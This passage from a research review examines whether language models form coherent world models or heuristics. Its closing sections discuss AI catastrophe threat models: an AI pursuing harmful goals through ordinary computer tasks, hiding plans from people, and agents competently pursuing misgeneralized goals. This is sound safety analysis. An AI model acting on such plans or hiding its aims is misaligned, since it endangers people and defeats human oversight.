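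The researchers then applied their compression test to puzzles with incomplete clues. Here a state is the set of seating plans that the clues still allow. "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because both leave only the orders B-A-C and C-A-B. A model that judges "B is in seat 1" possible after the first clue should also judge it possible after the second. The distinction test used clues that lead to different states, and measured how often a model recognised statements possible in one state but not the other.

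| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The paper's text says that no model scored above 40% on compression, but its own results for the larger Qwen model contradict this.

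GPT-4's low score can't come from rare errors, as the random-walk taxi network's might. The researchers tested only five statements for each pair of clue sets, and a pair failed if there was even one disagreement. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4 would have to contradict itself on about 27% of statements to score 0.21. It scored this low even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

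The contrast with its perfect score is less clear than it looks, because the two tests require different things. With complete clues, a model has to find one arrangement. With incomplete clues, it has to consider several arrangements and judge whether a statement is possible, which it could confuse with whether the statement must be true. That would be a real weakness, but it might lie more in how the model understands the question than in how it represents the seating. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have long replaced the ones tested.

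### Swapping names in a family tree

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) edited the activations of 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, because answers alone can't show how a language model stores a set of relations. The models read two facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and answered questions about relations the text did not state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. They did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on familiar families.

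The researchers then gave a model a second text, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They replaced the activations at the first "Beth" in the original text with those at "Eve". If a model stores the relation as a label on the person, the label should move with Eve's activations, and her mother should still be Daisy. If it stores a family structure with separate places for names, Eve should take Beth's place in that structure.

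The second prediction was right. The models answered as if Eve's mother were Alice and her daughter were Carol. Similar results held for other relations, including age comparisons and biological interaction networks, whenever a model could do the task. A collection of rules about particular names can't easily explain this, because the same structure worked for any name the researchers inserted.

Qin and colleagues report, however, that the models mainly store separate links between pairs of people and combine them when a question requires it, rather than placing everyone in one overall coordinate system as a map would. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) does describe something like coordinates for physical space, with spatial relations that correspond to consistent geometric operations inside a language model. The study covers a limited set of static relations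 and did not test movement from one arrangement to another, which a taxi's map would need to represent.

### A map in the activations that the model does not use

A language model may also form a map from its prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid or a line. The prompt listed either the words along a long random walk through the grid or pairs of neighbouring words from the line, without describing the layout.

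As the list grew, the activations of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models for words at neighbouring points became more similar, and distances between activations matched distances on the grid better. The models could also continue the walk with a valid next word, as long as the list was part of their own reply.

The models did much worse when the same list was in the user's message, although only a few formatting tokens separated it from the reply. The layout was at least as clear in their activations as before. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation *inert*, meaning that researchers can read it but the model doesn't use it for the task.

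Their second test required a model to apply the layout. In the nine-intersection town, A3 might be "lamp", A1 "river", B3 "coin" and B1 "glove". After seeing examples such as "lamp → river", which go two blocks south, the model should answer "coin" with "glove". The Gemma and OLMo models got about 40% right on four-by-four grids, for both two-step rules and easier one-step rules. Picking a random neighbour from the walk would give 33% for one-step rules. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty.

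The layout was also less clear in the activations of the example words than it had been during the walk. The layout may never have been a map in a useful sense. Neighbouring words keep appearing close together in a random walk, so a network that mixes some information from recent words into each new one would make neighbours similar without representing the grid as a whole. The study's similarity measures could not easily distinguish this mixing from a real map.

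### Reasoning models on the same grids

Lepori and colleagues then tested four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. Without coordinates, they often identified the walk as coming from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, but they sometimes failed even though the scoring didn't check where they placed the words.

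Most of these models could still name a valid next word on a grid. Both results would make sense if the models stored the walk as links between pairs of words, as Qin and colleagues found in open models. Links are enough to name a neighbour, but the walk never labels directions, so a model must fit all the links together to tell which neighbour lies to the south. This is much easier on a line, because each word has at most two neighbours. Nobody has tested this explanation on the closed models, whose activations outside researchers can't examine.

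Written reasoning did not help consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when the researchers cut its reasoning to a minimum, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with none. Newer models have since replaced all four models in the study, which doesn't show how the newer ones would do.

Training can also target the missing ability by having language models predict how text-based environments respond. *From Word to World* (2026) reports that models given enough of this training captured coherent dynamics in five such environments. The benefit for AI agents depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training covered.

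The arithmetic studies leave a similar gap because they examined only answers that a model gives in one step. A model that writes out its work can split 226 − 68 into 16 − 8, 11 − 6 and 1 − 0, all subtractions that it has processed many times in training. Heuristics that are unreliable for large numbers might then be accurate enough for each step, and the written method would supply the structure that the neurons lack. Neither study tested whether reasoning models work this way.

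## What makes training produce a coherent model rather than heuristics?

Writing out intermediate steps can help a transformer because its fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do in a row before it outputs a token. A network with fewer layers than moves, such as Othello-GPT, has to work out the state of the game without updating it once per move. What a network learns also depends on its size, its training data, the training objective and how long it trains.

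### Counting instead of keeping track

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how a network with few layers can track a state over many moves. A world with finitely many states follows

*q*ₜ = *δ*(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ),

where *q*ₜ is the state after move *t*, *σ*ₜ is the move and *δ* is the rule that turns one state into the next. A recurrent network can apply *δ* once per move for as long as the sequence lasts. Liu and colleagues use the word *shortcut* for a network that gives exactly the right states with far fewer layers than moves.

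The simplest case is parity, which can be pictured as a lamp that is initially off. Each 1 in the sequence flips the lamp's switch, and each 0 does nothing. For 1 0 1 1, tracking the lamp step by step gives on, on, off, on. A transformer can compute the final state in a single layer. Attention weights all four positions equally, giving an average of three-quarters, which corresponds to three 1s. The neurons then map 3 to "odd", so the lamp is on.

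Converting the count to odd or even is the weak point. Standard neurons don't have a repeating response that would separate odd numbers from even ones in general, so they have to learn something like a table, with "odd" for 47 and "even" for 48. Fewer than one in a billion random sequences of 100 items, with 0 and 1 equally likely, contain exactly 80 ones. A network that trains on a million such sequences will almost certainly never see that count, so it has no reliable entry for it. The step-by-step method only requires learning what a press does when the lamp is off and when it is on, and nearly every training sequence shows both.

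Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 tasks of this kind, using sequences of 100 items. On every task, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences like those in training. But accuracy on parity fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half, and fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network stayed 100% accurate in both tests. The transformers did worst on counts that were rare in training, as one would expect if they relied on a table. However, Liu and colleagues did not trace the calculation inside them.

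So a shortcut can be an exact algorithm in theory and still behave like a bundle of heuristics after training. The shortcut depends on the count, which is not part of the lamp's state, and the training data may cover every state without covering every count.

Counting also works in the nine-intersection town, where the number of moves east minus the number of moves west gives the taxi's column. Counting fails when a walker moves along a line with a wall at each end and stays in place when a wall blocks a move. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for this task, because a network can find the last time the walker was at a wall and count from that point. In a network they trained on the task, some attention heads picked out the times when the walker was at a wall.

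### How many layers does a shortcut need?

A network can also combine moves before it knows which state they apply to. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then repeats both swaps. The order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two is the same as moving the first cup to the end. Doing that twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB, so two operations replace four. Each further layer doubles the number of moves that one combined move can cover, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

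Liu and colleagues prove that a shortcut of this kind exists for any world with finitely many states. The shortcut needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence, if the world can be built from counters, like the lamp, and memories that a move can overwrite. No fixed number of layers is enough for arbitrary shuffles of five objects, unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

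The general method needs very wide networks. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the length of the vectors grows in proportion to the number of states, and the width of the neuron layers grows with the square of that number. Three cups have only six orders, but chess and Othello have far more board positions than any network has neurons. A network for those games has to use regularities in the rules or approximate. A shortage of layers can't explain why the random-walk taxi network loses track of its location, because it has 48 layers and its rides have at most 100 moves. Width may matter more, because the directions that represent intersections overlap.

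To find out which methods networks learn, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models, mostly ones with 160 million parameters, to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. None of the networks seemed to update the order one shuffle at a time. Some combined shuffles in growing groups, as in the cup example. Others first worked out the parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. An even number of swaps can only turn ABC into ABC, BCA or CAB, so knowing the parity rules out half of the orders. These networks then found the exact order by combining shuffles.

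Probes and interventions supported these descriptions, although Li and colleagues caution that the real calculations are probably more complicated. Both kinds of network were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. The ones that didn't use parity generally did better on longer sequences. Networks that used parity could still get it right at lengths where they got the order wrong, so the heuristic worked on longer sequences than the full calculation did.

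The method a network learned depended largely on chance, and changing only the order of the training examples could change it. Training networks on parity alone first led them to use the parity method for the full task, so an easy rule learned early can influence the algorithm a network ends up with.

### What writing the state down changes

A model that writes out its steps reads each one back as input, so the number of operations it can do in a row grows with the length of its text. In the lamp example, it can write "on" or "off" after every item. Each new step then depends only on the last word it wrote and the next item, so it doesn't have to count. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this, with attention that favoured recent positions. These networks remained perfectly accurate on unfamiliar mixtures of 0s and 1s and on longer sequences.

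A taxi ride is also a written record, but it lists moves rather than intersections, so the network has to reconstruct its position from its internal activations at every step. If the training rides had named each intersection, tracking position would probably have been much easier, although the network would still have had to learn the streets.

*StateBench*, introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), tests how far current models can track states. Its problems list up to 64,000 changes to a set of variables and ask for the final values. They come in four levels of difficulty:

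- A variable keeps the value it first received.
- A later value can replace an earlier one.
- A change can depend on the variable's own value, as in "add 5 to x". The lamp belongs here.
- Two variables can swap values, as the cups do.

The researchers trained networks of 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 changes. Transformers learned the two easiest levels at those lengths but got worse on longer problems, either immediately or at about ten times the training length, depending on how they encoded positions. They didn't fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recent type of recurrent network, handled the first three levels at every length tested. On swaps, the better version of it worked up to about ten times the training length.

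Four leading commercial models from 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance when the problem reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This shows that large models also lose track of a state when a task is long enough, even though each change is trivial. They may still have a method for tracking the variables, because a model that wrote out every change and got 9,999 in 10,000 right would have only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 changes without a mistake.

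### Simple statistics come first

Training time matters because networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 saved copies of language models from different stages of training. They tried to predict the probability that each copy gave to a word from three simple measures:

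- how common the word is
- how often it follows the few words before it
- how similar its meaning is to that of the context

At first, the models' predictions mostly followed word frequency. They then came to depend more on the preceding word, then on the preceding two words, and so on up to four, the most the researchers tested. The same phases appeared in transformers and two other types of network, and in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At the peak, the three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. That share later fell but stayed at half or more, even in the largest models.

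Phrases are common partly because they describe common situations, so even a predictor with a perfect understanding of the world would agree with phrase counts much of the time. These figures therefore don't mean that half of a trained model is heuristics. The change during training is more informative. The largest models began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks at the stage when predictions were following the simple measures less and less closely.

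In some small networks, an algorithm eventually replaces memorised answers. In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks soon memorised the answers they saw but got the missing ones wrong. Long afterwards, with no change in the data, they began to get the missing answers right. This is called *grokking*, or delayed generalisation. Nanda and colleagues later studied a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition using sines and cosines, much like the Clock algorithm in larger language models. The circuit for this algorithm had formed gradually while test accuracy was still poor, and the memorised answers faded later.

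Those experiments penalised large weights, which favours a compact rule over a table once both fit the data. They also repeated a small dataset thousands of times, whereas a large language model sees much of its text only a few times, so a rule may not replace the table there. The arithmetic heuristics in Pythia built up steadily and were never replaced. In those of Li and colleagues' networks that used parity, the early heuristic became part of the final method. The taxi network is closer to delayed generalization, since it learned to distinguish intersections long after nearly all its moves had become legal.

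### Training a network to predict its own next state

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the next token. A transformer can look back at any earlier token when it needs to, so nothing forces it to keep a complete record of the current state in one place. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, changed the objective to encourage such a record. Their method, NextLat, works as follows:

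- The transformer reads the sequence so far, produces its final vector *h*ₜ and predicts the next token from it as usual.
- A small second network receives only *h*ₜ and the true next token, and predicts the transformer's next vector, *h*ₜ₊₁.
- Training penalises the difference between the predicted vector and the real one. It also penalises the second network if its vector implies different probabilities for the token after that.
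- The second network continues from its own prediction for several more tokens, with the same penalties.

During training, the researchers hold the real vector fixed as a target so that the transformer can't reduce the penalty by making all its vectors alike. After training, they can discard the second network.

Suppose a taxi in the nine-intersection town is at B2 and the next move is north. The second network can't see the earlier moves, so it can predict the vector for B3 only if *h*ₜ contains the taxi's position. A list of the moves that are legal at B2 would not be enough. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network meets both objectives perfectly, *h*ₜ is a *belief state*, which means that

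P(future tokens | *h*ₜ) = P(future tokens | all tokens so far).

A belief state contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. The theorem doesn't establish how closely a real network will approximate one, or that the network's description of the city will be simple.

Another way to change the objective is to train the network to predict several future tokens at once, which is called multi-token prediction. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show that this makes the internal representations of histories that lead to the same future more similar. It can also create false connections. Suppose the training data contain only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. From A, the network learns to expect E two steps ahead. Because both C and D lead to E, training pushes the network to predict both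 as next steps from A, even though no street runs from A to D.

On an artificial street network, training to predict four tokens raised the average probability of such an illegal step about sixfold, from 0.002% with ordinary training to 0.013%. Zhong and colleagues reduced it to 0.008% by adding two penalties. One pulls the network's prediction for a later step towards the vector it produces after reading the true moves up to that step. The other pulls the prediction towards the vector for the target token.

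Both groups tested their methods on the Manhattan taxi rides. The table gives the share of rides with random detours that each network completed.

| Study | Training rides | Chance of a detour per move | Next token only | Several tokens | Predicts internal states too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Random walks | 75% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Shortest paths | 1% | 69.2% | 71.6% | 73.3% |

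The two rows aren't comparable because their training rides and detour rates differ. Within the first row, multi-token prediction did as well as NextLat, so the better handling of detours may come from looking further ahead. But NextLat had the best compression score, 0.71 compared with 0.64 for multi-token prediction and 0.65 for ordinary training. In the similar comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, predicting the next state raised the share of completed rides by only one percentage point.

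The improvement in the second row is small but probably real, since it is about twice its standard error. The best network still failed on more than a quarter of rides with rare detours, and its compression score rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. A better objective does not seem to make up for training on rides that leave out most of what a taxi can do.

NextLat helped more on some planning puzzles. In Countdown, where a model combines given numbers to reach a target, NextLat with one-step lookahead solved 54.8% of problems, compared with 33.1% for ordinary training and 39.2% for multi-token prediction. The gains were much smaller in language models with 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, while next-word prediction became slightly worse.

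### What expert behaviour leaves out

Taxi networks trained on random walks learned far more about Manhattan than those trained on efficient routes, and networks trained on random Othello games did better than those trained on championship games. The likely reason is that random data includes many different histories that lead to the same state, and many different moves from it. A network that tracks the state can use what it learns from one history to predict what follows another that leads to the same state, while a network that learns separate rules for each history would need far more examples.

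Experts rarely make bad moves, so their games contain little information about what happens after one. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a network trained on good chess games can't easily learn whether a missing move is illegal or just foolish. It can predict experts' moves well without learning the difference.

Their own chess results complicate the case for random data. A network trained on 500,000 high-quality games made an error in 82.3% of games against random moves, compared with 95.4% for one trained on 500,000 random games. The amount of data can't explain this gap, but shorter games may again account for it, so the result doesn't show that good games teach the rules better.

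Human text is purposeful too. People describe the route they took more often than the streets they passed by, and a published program usually doesn't include the versions that crashed. But text is much more varied than the shortest routes through a city, because it comes from many people with different aims and includes failed repairs, arguments and questions from beginners.

Random text would not be a useful substitute for random taxi rides, which are informative because every move still has to follow a real street. The closest equivalent for a language model is a record of what happens after many different actions, including poor ones. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a way to create such records. In ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks, the researchers started with 14,506 expert actions and the situations in which they occurred. For each situation,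 they also sampled three actions that the expert did not take and trained the model on what the environment did next. This exposes the model to the consequences of poor actions without training it to imitate them.

The amount of context a network receives matters as well as the variety of the data. In the orbit experiments, networks given many past positions represented ellipses best, while those given only two represented forces best. The easiest way to predict well depends on what information is available, and training may not push a network towards a different model that would generalise better.

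### Does scale remove the heuristics?

Larger models can represent more detail and often rely less on simple patterns. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models' predictions moved further from individual word frequencies during training. In *StateBench*, model size was one of the main factors in how accurate general language models were. A transformer with 275 million parameters fell to chance on the easiest level once problems were longer than its initial training texts, while models with seven billion parameters still did well.

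But larger models still depended on familiar patterns. *StateBench* presented the same problems in six formats, including computer code and spreadsheet cells. Small models could be nearly perfect in one format and close to chance in another, although the changes to the variables were identical. The seven-billion-parameter models were less sensitive to format but still handled long problems better in some formats than in others. All the general models, whether trained for the study or downloaded, scored at chance on swaps at every length.

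Network size also had little effect on which method Li and colleagues' networks learned for tracking shuffles. The type of network and its earlier training mattered much more. A larger network can represent a better algorithm, but it can also store more special cases, and the two approaches may fit the training data equally well.

Kumar and colleagues make a stronger objection in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They dispute the common belief that internal representations improve as models grow, and propose that standard training tends to produce *fractured* and *entangled* representations. In a fractured representation, a network stores the same knowledge in several disconnected places. In an entangled one, changing one behaviour also affects others that should be independent of it.

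A map with three separate records of the same bridge would be fractured. If the bridge closed and someone corrected only one record, the other two would still produce routes across it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that ordinary test data mostly does not reveal such flaws, because two networks can give the same outputs and still respond differently to an intervention. Good benchmark scores from a larger model would therefore not refute the hypothesis.

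The main evidence from Kumar and colleagues comes from very small networks that each draw a single image. Networks trained in the standard way had much less orderly representations than networks from an open-ended evolutionary search that drew the same pictures. This shows that networks can produce identical outputs with very different representations, but large language models must fit far more varied data, which may push them towards shared structure. The random-walk taxi network was also trained in the standard way, and a single direction per intersection was enough to change its moves in most of the teleportation tests. Repeating those tests on networks of several sizes, all trained on the same rides for the same number of passes, would show whether scale makes the map more orderly or only more detailed.

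## What does a brittle model of the world imply for pursuing goals?

If models keep some of their heuristics as they grow, they may also keep failing in unfamiliar conditions. The brittleness argument treats this as reassuring. In full, it runs:

1. AI systems trained by prediction have a grasp of the world that breaks down in conditions unlike their training.
2. An AI can't pursue a goal in conditions where its grasp of the world breaks down.
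3. To cause a catastrophe by pursuing a harmful goal, an AI would have to act in such conditions for many steps.
4. Later systems will have the same weakness.
5. So AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing a harmful goal.

The closest published argument comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who doubts that a very intelligent AI would pursue any single goal consistently. He expects such systems to be inconsistent rather than ignorant of how the world works, but he reaches a similar conclusion, that AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to overthrow humanity in pursuit of the wrong goal.

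The first premise is true of only some networks. The taxi networks trained on efficient routes failed after almost any detour, while the one trained on random walks handled most detours. The other premises concern how much a poor world model limits what an AI can do, and for how long.

### Long goals require an accurate model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can't be good at achieving a wide range of long goals unless its behaviour contains an accurate model of its world. A goal here is a series of subgoals, such as "reach C3, then return to A1", or a choice between two such series. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where every state is reachable from every other and the chances of each outcome never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always has at least two actions.

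The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a bridge is sometimes closed, and a researcher lets a taxi pursue either of two goals that can't both be met: get across at least six times in ten tries, or find the bridge closed at least five times in ten. A competent taxi picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its first move is evidence of how often the bridge is open. By changing the numbers, the researcher can narrow the estimate without looking inside the taxi's network.

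Let *P* be the true chance that an action in one state leads to a certain next state, and *P̂* the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The agent can handle goals with up to *n* subgoals, and its chance of success on each is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If the bridge is open half the time and *δ* is 0.1, an agent that can handle 201 subgoals must have that probability right to within about 5 percentage points. An agent that can handle only five could be off by as much as 37 points.

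The contrapositive of the theorem limits how well an agent with a poor model can pursue goals. Suppose the taxi's choices imply that the bridge is open 70% of the time, when the truth is 50%. Then there is at least one goal with 15 subgoals on which the taxi falls more than 10% short of the best possible success rate.

This supports the premise that pursuing goals depends on a good grasp of the world, but only for agents that must achieve every goal in a large set. A taxi whose map lacks one quiet street may fail on trips that require that street but still reach every other destination.

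The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If the bridge is closed for one crossing in a hundred, even the agent with 201 subgoals could behave as if the bridge were always open, because the permitted error is slightly more than 1%. An agent can therefore be very competent in normal conditions and unprepared for the unusual ones that the brittleness argument is about.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formal guarantee was useless, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

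### What the theorem leaves out

An agent with one narrow goal doesn't need a general model. A computer worm can spread through thousands of machines by repeating a few fixed steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can perfectly pursue goals that concern only the next state even when its choices contain no information about how likely different outcomes are. Their theorem therefore gives little reassurance about a system that can do one harmful thing well.

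A harmful plan can keep an AI in familiar conditions, since copying files, sending messages and moving money are ordinary tasks for an AI that works on computers. An AI might also choose plans that keep it in such conditions, much as Balogh and Jelasity's chess network seemed to avoid illegal moves by steering games towards positions like those in its training. A plan to take control of a country would more plausibly lead into unfamiliar conditions, because it would provoke reactions that no training data contain.

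The theorem is about new goals in an unchanged world, whereas a closed street changes the world itself. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what, which is more than it needs to know to pursue new goals in an unchanged world. Suppose a warning light is always on when a gate is shut. An agent can plan well in that world without knowing whether the light controls the gate or the gate controls the light, but once someone disconnects the light, it needs to know which. Competence across many goals therefore doesn't guarantee competence in changed conditions, which supports the brittleness argument.

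The proof covers only agents that can see the whole state of the world, and few real agents can. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), argues that the conclusion also holds for agents that see only part of it.

The theorem shows that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices, but not that the agent plans with it. A researcher could recover the same model from the choices of a large enough bundle of heuristics. The random-walk taxi network reaches most destinations by following a simple sense of the goal's direction, without searching for a route. An AI's danger depends on how robust its behaviour is, whether the network produces it with a world model or with heuristics.

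### One slip in a hundred

Suppose an AI has a plan with 200 steps, and at each step it has a 1% chance of making a mistake that will ruin the plan unless corrected. If it corrects none of these mistakes, it completes the plan 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it corrects nine in ten, the chance of ruining the plan falls to 0.1% per step, and it completes the plan 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰), even though its model of the world is no better. An AI with a faulty model can therefore carry out long plans if it notices its mistakes and has a chance to correct them.

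In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure fitted data on AI agents about as well as a more complicated curve. The data came from METR, which measures the length of tasks that agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. If the risk is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

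METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer agents were much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action, but still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. How often an agent recovers from mistakes depends on the setting as well as the agent. A programmer's tests expose an error at once and allow another try. An AI carrying out a plan it had to hide from people would have much less opportunity to recover, because a single visible mistake could end the plan.

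Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on, which would make long plans easier than the simple calculation implies. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a risk of 0.1% per step and the other half 2%:

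| Steps | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 52% |
| 200 | 82% | 2% | 42% |

If every task had the same constant risk of failure per step, a 52% success rate at 100 steps would fall to 27% at 200. When the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the average success rate falls much more slowly, as if the agent became safer during a task. Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to distinguish this effect from a risk that actually falls. The estimates for five leading models are evidence against a falling risk, but they rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and a newer version of the data gave a less clear result.

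### When every attempt breaks at the same place

The slip-and-repair calculation assumes that slips are random. If an agent's map contains a street that doesn't exist, the agent will try to use it on every attempt, and checking the plan against the same map won't reveal the problem.

Two agents might each complete 13% of a large set of plans. The first fails at random, so with ten tries at each plan it would complete about 75% of them at least once. The second has fixed gaps in its model and fails every plan that runs into them, so it would still complete only 13% after ten tries. An evaluator who sees only a single success rate can't tell these agents apart, although the first is far more dangerous if it can fail and try again.

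Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data which found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. Part of the excess may come from shared technical faults or from agents that do nearly the same thing on each run. The rest suggests that failures are often concentrated in particular tasks.

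Even a systematic gap in its world model won't stop an agent that can find a way around it. A taxi that runs into a wall where its map has a street could mark the street as closed and choose another route. The networks in the taxi study couldn't do this because their weights stayed fixed and their input contained no reports of failure. An agent that reads error messages and keeps notes has a better chance of recovering.

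### Losing the goal and keeping the skill

The brittleness argument assumes that competence fails first in an unfamiliar situation. At least three things can happen:

- The agent's competence fails. A taxi bound for C3 drives off the edge of town.
- The agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The taxi drives smoothly to the place where most of its training rides ended.
- The agent behaves erratically. It heads for a different place on each attempt, or changes its mind on the way.

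Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to show experimentally that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but the researchers placed it randomly during testing. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

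After the change, the agent could still move through a level, but its behaviour no longer matched the intended goal, because "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity with two visual features. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

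"Goal" here describes an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward but its actions fit the pursuit of some other reward better than they fit a mechanism with no goal. An agent could meet that definition with a bundle of heuristics for running and jumping to the right.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that competently pursuing the wrong goal is potentially more dangerous than failing through incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. This partly agrees with the brittleness argument. But that argument depends on brittleness damaging competence, and in CoinRun brittleness left the agent competent but pursuing the wrong goal.

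### The hot mess

Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the more erratic its behaviour is and the less it looks like the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. He tested this by surveying researchers he knew. Five of them ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters often disagreed about coherence, and he describes the survey as a pilot.

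The survey doesn't show that incoherent agents are safe. One critic, discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, reads the argument as assuming that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently. Humans are a counterexample, since they were rated less coherent than simpler animals in the survey and have driven many of those animals to extinction. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggests asking how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

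Sohl-Dickstein recognises this problem. He treats an agent's effective capability as its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 50% to 20%, effective capability still rises from 5 to 20.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements. They ran each model on the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

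error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error the model makes consistently, and variance is the error that comes from differences between its attempts. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on programming tasks and questions about science, general knowledge and safety.

Errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions explain some of this, because they take longer. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half, but their errors varied much more.

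In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the transformers got larger, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

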